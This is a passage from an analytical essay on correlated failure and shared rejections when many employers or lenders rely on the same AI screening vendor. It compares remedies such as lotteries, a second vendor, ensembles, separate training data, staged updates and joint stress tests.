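Suppose each employer also interviews a random 10% of the applicants whom the software rejects. A rejected applicant then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting no interview anywhere. The number of people with no interview falls from 400 to about 140.

The ratio doesn't change. Each employer's rejection rate drops from 40% to 36%, so the independence baseline is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, the same factor as the observed rate. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the policy had achieved nothing, even though it got interviews for 260 people.

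If the number of interviews is fixed, each employer has to drop 40 recommended applicants to fit the 40 it draws. About 140 people still get no interview, but each employer's rejection rate stays at 40%, so this time the ratio falls to about 1,300. About half of the 600 recommended applicants lose at least one interview, but almost none lose all ten. If the lottery allocated jobs instead of interviews, each winner would displace someone else, and the number of people out of work would not change.

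These figures assume each employer makes its own draw. If the vendor drew once and sent everyone the same result, 360 of the 400 would still get no interview.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's weighted lottery to decisions made with machine learning. This lottery sometimes gives a place to a very weak candidate over a very strong one, so they also offer a partial lottery. With 250 places and 1,000 applicants, the top 125 applicants get places outright and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125 places.

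In a simulation, several decision-makers saw nearly the same scores and had places for a quarter of applicants. When the scores followed a bell curve, the partial lottery lowered the expected quality of the people selected by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it cut the number of applicants rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss records from 2003, using a hypothetical programme to help people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Selecting the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk identified such people about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

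Another method did better by randomizing among people whose predictions were unstable. The researchers trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the training data. People whom all 11 models placed in the top quarter got help automatically, and those whom only some models placed there entered a lottery weighted by the number of models that did. With random forests, the lottery allocated 32% of the places but reduced the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomizing the same number of places near the cutoff reduced it to 63.7%.

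Jain and colleagues restrict their proposal to scarce goods. They would not randomize criminal verdicts, because each defendant's case must be judged on its own merits. For the same reason, a lottery would be a poor remedy for the banks' false fraud flags, where correcting a mistake takes nothing from anyone else.

Hiring some rejected applicants by lottery would not prevent the vendor's servers from failing, but it could help employers discover that they are all making the same mistake. An employer normally never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. If the applicants hired by lottery do as well as everyone else, the software's criterion is probably wrong, and all ten employers can find out before they have relied on it for years.

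### A second vendor

Moving five of the ten employers to a second vendor helps applicants only if the two vendors judge people differently. If each vendor rejects 400 people and their decisions are independent, about 160 people are rejected by both, and the ratio falls to about 1,500. If the vendors trained on much the same data and both reject the same 320 people, it falls only to about 3,100. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a regulator shouldn't assume independence.

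The effect on outages depends on what the two products rely on. Suppose a screening service works only if the vendor's latest update, a base model from an AI developer and a cloud host all work. Each fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | All ten employers stop | At least five employers stop |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 1 day in 330 | 1 day in 330 |
| Two vendors, same base model and host | 1 day in 500 | 1 day in 250 |
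| Two vendors, same host only | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 200 |
| Two vendors, nothing shared | 1 day in 111,000 | 1 day in 170 |

Hiring a second vendor without checking what it shares with the first removes only a third of the risk that every employer's system stops at once. Using different base models removes another third, and using different hosts removes nearly all the rest. But partial stoppages become twice as common, so the change would do more harm than good if losing five employers' systems were enough to cause the disaster.

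Traders can be given different models more easily than different information. The algebra in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* implies that mixing model families leaves in place whatever affects every trader. Suppose that 30% of the variation in traders' behaviour (apart from their response to mispricing) comes from their model family, 20% from circumstances common to everyone and 50% from the individual trader. The correlation between two traders is then 0.5 if they use the same model family and 0.2 if they use different ones. In a large market, splitting the traders evenly between two families lowers the average correlation from 0.5 to 0.35. Splitting them evenly among ten lowers it to 0.23, but no number of families can lower it below 0.2.

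Employers have some incentive to diversify on their own. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a firm whose competitors all rely on one algorithm can find good candidates those competitors have overlooked by collecting new information. This rewards the firm for judging people differently, but not for checking whether its new vendor rents servers from the same company as the old one.

Governments may have to do that checking. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party", which lets regulators oversee its services to those firms. Bruce (2026) reported that the government expected to decide on the first designations this year. Designation would give regulators a closer view of a supplier that many firms share, but it would not add a second one.

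### One ensemble for everyone

An ensemble takes the opposite approach, with all the employers using one ranking that combines many models. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Employers saw those values with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5.

Under ordinary monoculture, every firm made the same error about a given candidate, while under polyculture each firm made its own. Under the ensemble, every firm used the average of the polyculture firms' estimates. In one set of simulations, the firms took turns hiring one person each. In another, each firm had ten jobs and candidates had preferences among firms. In every case, the ensemble chose the best candidates, polyculture did almost as well, and ordinary monoculture did worse than both.

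The ensemble won because averaging cancels errors. With ten firms, the error in the pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 0.16. Polyculture produces the same ten estimates, but each firm uses only its own. The ensemble's advantage would shrink if the firms tended to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the standard deviation of the pooled error would be 0.37.

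Hedden and Raghavan also examined whether a shared ranking stops firms from discovering good people. If a strong candidate has an unlucky start, firms that always hire whoever looks best may never try that candidate again. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, ordinary monoculture led to less productive hires than polyculture, and at the end an observer with all the firms' information would have misjudged more of the candidates. The ensemble led to much more productive hires than polyculture, and the observer would have misjudged about as many candidates under either system. The simulation assumed that every firm could see how well every other firm's employees performed, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic.

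They also doubt that ensembles are practical. Two firms might use the same CVs, but one might add a personality test and the other a social media search. A central developer might not find it worthwhile to collect both. Pooling the judgements of human hiring managers would require every manager to assess every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation.

If the ten employers adopted an ensemble and still rejected 400 people each, the ratio would stay at 3,800, the highest possible at that rejection rate. The rejected candidates would more often be the weaker ones, but the ratio would not measure that improvement.

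The ensemble could also become a single point of failure. If it needs an answer from all ten models and each is unavailable on one day in 1,000, it stops on about one day in 100. If it can run on any one of them, their separate outages are very unlikely to stop it, but every employer still depends on the program that combines the scores.

How that program combines the models' scores affects what a corrupted model can do. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a theoretical ensemble that gives each candidate the highest score from any model. Under that rule, a single faulty model that gave enormous scores to random people could fill all ten employers' shortlists with them. Very large errors would also distort an average, but one bad model out of ten would have little effect on a median. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations measured hiring quality and did not include outages or corrupted models.

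### Training models to fail on different people

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. They answer with mathematical proofs, not experiments.

The easiest method is to train each model on its own data. If a model trained on a random sample misjudges a given person with probability q, then k models trained on separate samples all misjudge that person with probability qᵏ. With five models and a q of 10%, that chance is one in 100,000, but the developer needs five times as much data.

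Training five models on one dataset may not help, because the dataset may include nobody like a given applicant. If one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and all five models may then reject its members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200.

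Cohen and colleagues prove that better training methods cannot always avoid this. Reducing to γ the chance that every model fails a person may require the dataset to grow by a factor of at least a constant times log(1/γ).

In the proof, one case is positive and the many others are negative. If the sample doesn't contain the positive case, the developer can't tell which one it is. An accurate model can guess "positive" for only a few cases, because most such guesses would be wrong. If there aren't too many models, their positive guesses together cover less than half of the cases that could be the positive one, so they probably all miss it.

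Some errors come from the training method's own random choices, such as the order in which it processes the records. Rerunning the method can correct these. Cohen and colleagues show this for methods with a property called pointwise replicability. Fix the method's random choices, train it on two different samples, and it gives the same answer about any given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. A wrong answer from such a method then mostly reflects its random choices, so making new ones gives the person another chance. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

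P(all k models misjudge the person) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For example, if q is 5%, ρ is 1% and there are five models, the bound is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But this holds for only 90% of datasets, and a single model would already be right 95% of the time. Tuning a parameter in the theorem can improve the average over all datasets, but the upper bound on the chance of joint failure is still only slightly below 5%. A smaller ρ would help, but the amount of data needed grows at least roughly as fast as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend giving each model its own data unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

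If more data isn't available, training two models, each on half of the existing data, can still help. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier result showing that, with n records and a class of possible rules of complexity d, the chance that both models are wrong shrinks at least as fast as d/n. In the worst case, the error of one model trained on all the data shrinks only as (d/n) log(n/d). Two individually weaker models can therefore leave fewer people with no correct decision. The result assumes that some rule in the class is always right, which is a strong assumption for hiring or lending.

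None of this removes a weakness in a shared base model. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of handling a certain kind of applicant badly. If it does, each model built on it errs 80% of the time. Otherwise, each errs 5% of the time. Five models built on separate base models would all fail such an applicant about once in 33,000 cases, compared with about once in 30 if they shared one base model.

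The theory also assumes that the people a model evaluates resemble those in its training data. They may not in a recession, so a developer who follows the advice can expect fewer shared mistakes in normal times but has no guarantee of this in a crisis.

### Limiting the damage directly

Several cheaper measures don't change any decision about an applicant. A vendor can send each update to one employer first and to the other nine a day later. If the trial day reveals 90% of faulty updates, a faulty update reaches 1.9 employers on average instead of ten. The trial won't reveal a fault that appears only on a certain date or under unusual conditions.

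Delaying an update can be dangerous when it fixes a security hole. According to UK Finance (2026), a trade body, the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* indicates that advanced AI could shorten the time firms have to deal with vulnerabilities. A vendor might therefore stagger ordinary updates over days and urgent security fixes over hours.

Fallback procedures reduce the loss when prevention fails. An employer can keep the previous version of the software or have recruiters read some applications themselves. The fallback has to be unaffected by whatever caused the original failure, so an old version on the same failed server is useless. Staff also need practice, since their skills may fade while the software does the work.

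Fast recovery makes simultaneous failure less likely as well as less harmful. If two vendors that fail independently are each down 10% of the time, both are down together 1% of the time. If repairs take a tenth as long, each is down about 1% of the time, and both are down together about 0.01% of the time.

An exposure limit caps how much essential work may depend on one supplier. The country's payments, in the example described earlier, could continue if two of the ten payment companies failed, but not if three did. A sensible limit would therefore let each supplier serve at most two companies, so that any one supplier could fail without stopping the country's payments. The companies would need at least five suppliers, and the limit would also have to cover the suppliers' own suppliers.

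Joint exercises can reveal problems that no firm would find alone. Suppose all ten employers name the same standby vendor, which has room for three new clients. Each employer tests its plan separately and passes, but when the main vendor fails, seven of them are left without a replacement.

Official proposals address some of these risks. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI, with a final version due in October. According to the law firm Linklaters, they include adding AI-related cyber scenarios to tests and exercises, and managing supplier concentration and business continuity risks. In a comment to the FSB, the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, warned that practices adopted firm by firm may not fully address concentration, herding and correlated behaviour. The example of the standby vendor with three places illustrates this limitation.

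British lawmakers want something closer to a joint test. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests and accused them of a "wait and see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank disputed this and said it was already using scenario analysis and simulations. On 1 April, Bruce wrote, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that pose systemic risk, but that the risk could rise quickly. If that is right, regulators can still measure how the systems behave before firms depend on them more heavily.

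### The remedies compared

The predictions in this table follow from the arithmetic and theory above, and nobody has tested them on real employers. The starting point is ten employers that all use the same vendor.

| Remedy | Homogenization ratio | People rejected everywhere | Chance of simultaneous failure | Size of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for extra interviews | Unchanged | Far fewer | Unchanged for outages | Unchanged |
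| Lottery for existing interviews | Falls | Far fewer without an interview, but as many without a job | Unchanged for outages | Unchanged |
| Second vendor with the same data, base model and host | Falls slightly | Slightly fewer | Falls slightly | Unchanged if a shared part fails |
| Second vendor with nothing shared | Falls | Fewer, unless places are fixed | Falls sharply for a total stoppage, but partial ones become more common | Usually half the employers |
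| Shared ensemble | Stays at its maximum | As many, but weaker candidates on average | May rise or fall | All employers |
| Models trained on separate data | Falls | Fewer, unless places are fixed | Unchanged for outages, unknown in a crisis | Unknown |
| Staged updates | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls for faulty updates | Falls |
| Fallback and faster repair | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged | Falls if separate failures would have overlapped | Falls |
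| Exposure limit | Falls only if the new suppliers judge differently | Same condition | Falls | Falls |
| Joint exercise | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls if firms fix the causes they find | Falls if firms fix their plans |

A regulator worried about both harms will probably need two remedies. For instance, a lottery for interviews would address the harm to rejected applicants, and staged updates would address the risk of correlated failure. Both would have modest drawbacks, and neither would interfere with the other.

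### A before-and-after test

A test of any remedy should begin by identifying what the systems share. For each system, the auditor lists the vendor, training data, base model, data suppliers, cloud host, update channel and fallback, then asks each supplier for the same information about its own suppliers. The FSB's October 2025 report on monitoring AI offers a starting point. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) notes the FSB's concern about firms' reliance on a small number of providers, and Crowdfund Insider's *FSB Report Provides Guidelines on Monitoring AI Adoption in Financial Industry* (2025) describes direct and proxy indicators that authorities could track.

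The auditor next chooses stresses that match the map, such as a day-long outage of the shared host, a corrupted update, outdated income data or a false news report. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of correlation across whole populations of models. Those audits would have to include such conditions, because models whose agreement is harmless on ordinary inputs can go wrong together on false ones.

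Auditors put every system under the same stress at the same time, before and after the remedy is adopted. They can use copies of the systems for dangerous stresses, but they also need to switch the live systems to their fallbacks during quiet hours, because a copy on another host doesn't test the live system's host. They record how many systems fail together, how much essential work stops and how long recovery takes. A similar group of firms without the remedy should go through the same stresses on the same dates, so that auditors can check whether something else, such as a vendor's routine update, explains any change.

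Separately, the auditor runs one fixed set of applicants through all the systems on an ordinary day, both before and after the remedy, and counts the applicants whom every system rejects. The auditor reports that count and each system's rejection rate alongside the ratio.

Here are hypothetical results from two trials with ten lenders and 1,000 applicants. In one, the lenders retrain their models on separate data. In the other, they keep their models and add a standby host.

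| | Before | After retraining | After adding a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants each lender refuses | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Applicants all ten refuse | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Homogenization ratio | 1,900 | 190 | 1,900 |
| Lenders that stop when the main host fails | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hours until eight lenders are working again | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Lenders that misjudge most borrowers when income data is out of date | 10 | 10 | 10 |

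The standby host shortened an outage but didn't help any applicant on an ordinary day. Neither remedy dealt with the out-of-date data, a problem the auditor would have missed if the tests had covered only outages.

The test estimates what happens if a stress occurs, not how often it will occur. The auditor therefore doesn't have to wait years for a real shock, but the result covers only the stresses someone thought of. The auditor should keep some of them secret, or vendors may prepare only for the test.

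A test can miss a real improvement. An outage may have the same effect every time, but models can respond differently to each false report. Suppose half of the reports make the systems fail together before the remedy, and a quarter do afterward. The auditor would need about 60 different reports before the remedy and 60 after it to have a good chance of detecting that fall. The auditor should decide in advance how small a change counts as no real improvement.

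A remedy can lower the ratio while each system's rejection rate stays the same, yet leave the risk of correlated failure unchanged. This happens if the same stresses still stop as many systems and cause as much damage, and the damage takes as long to repair. When the lenders retrained their models, a regulator could credit them with offers to 180 more applicants, but the next failure of the host would still close all ten lenders for 30 hours.
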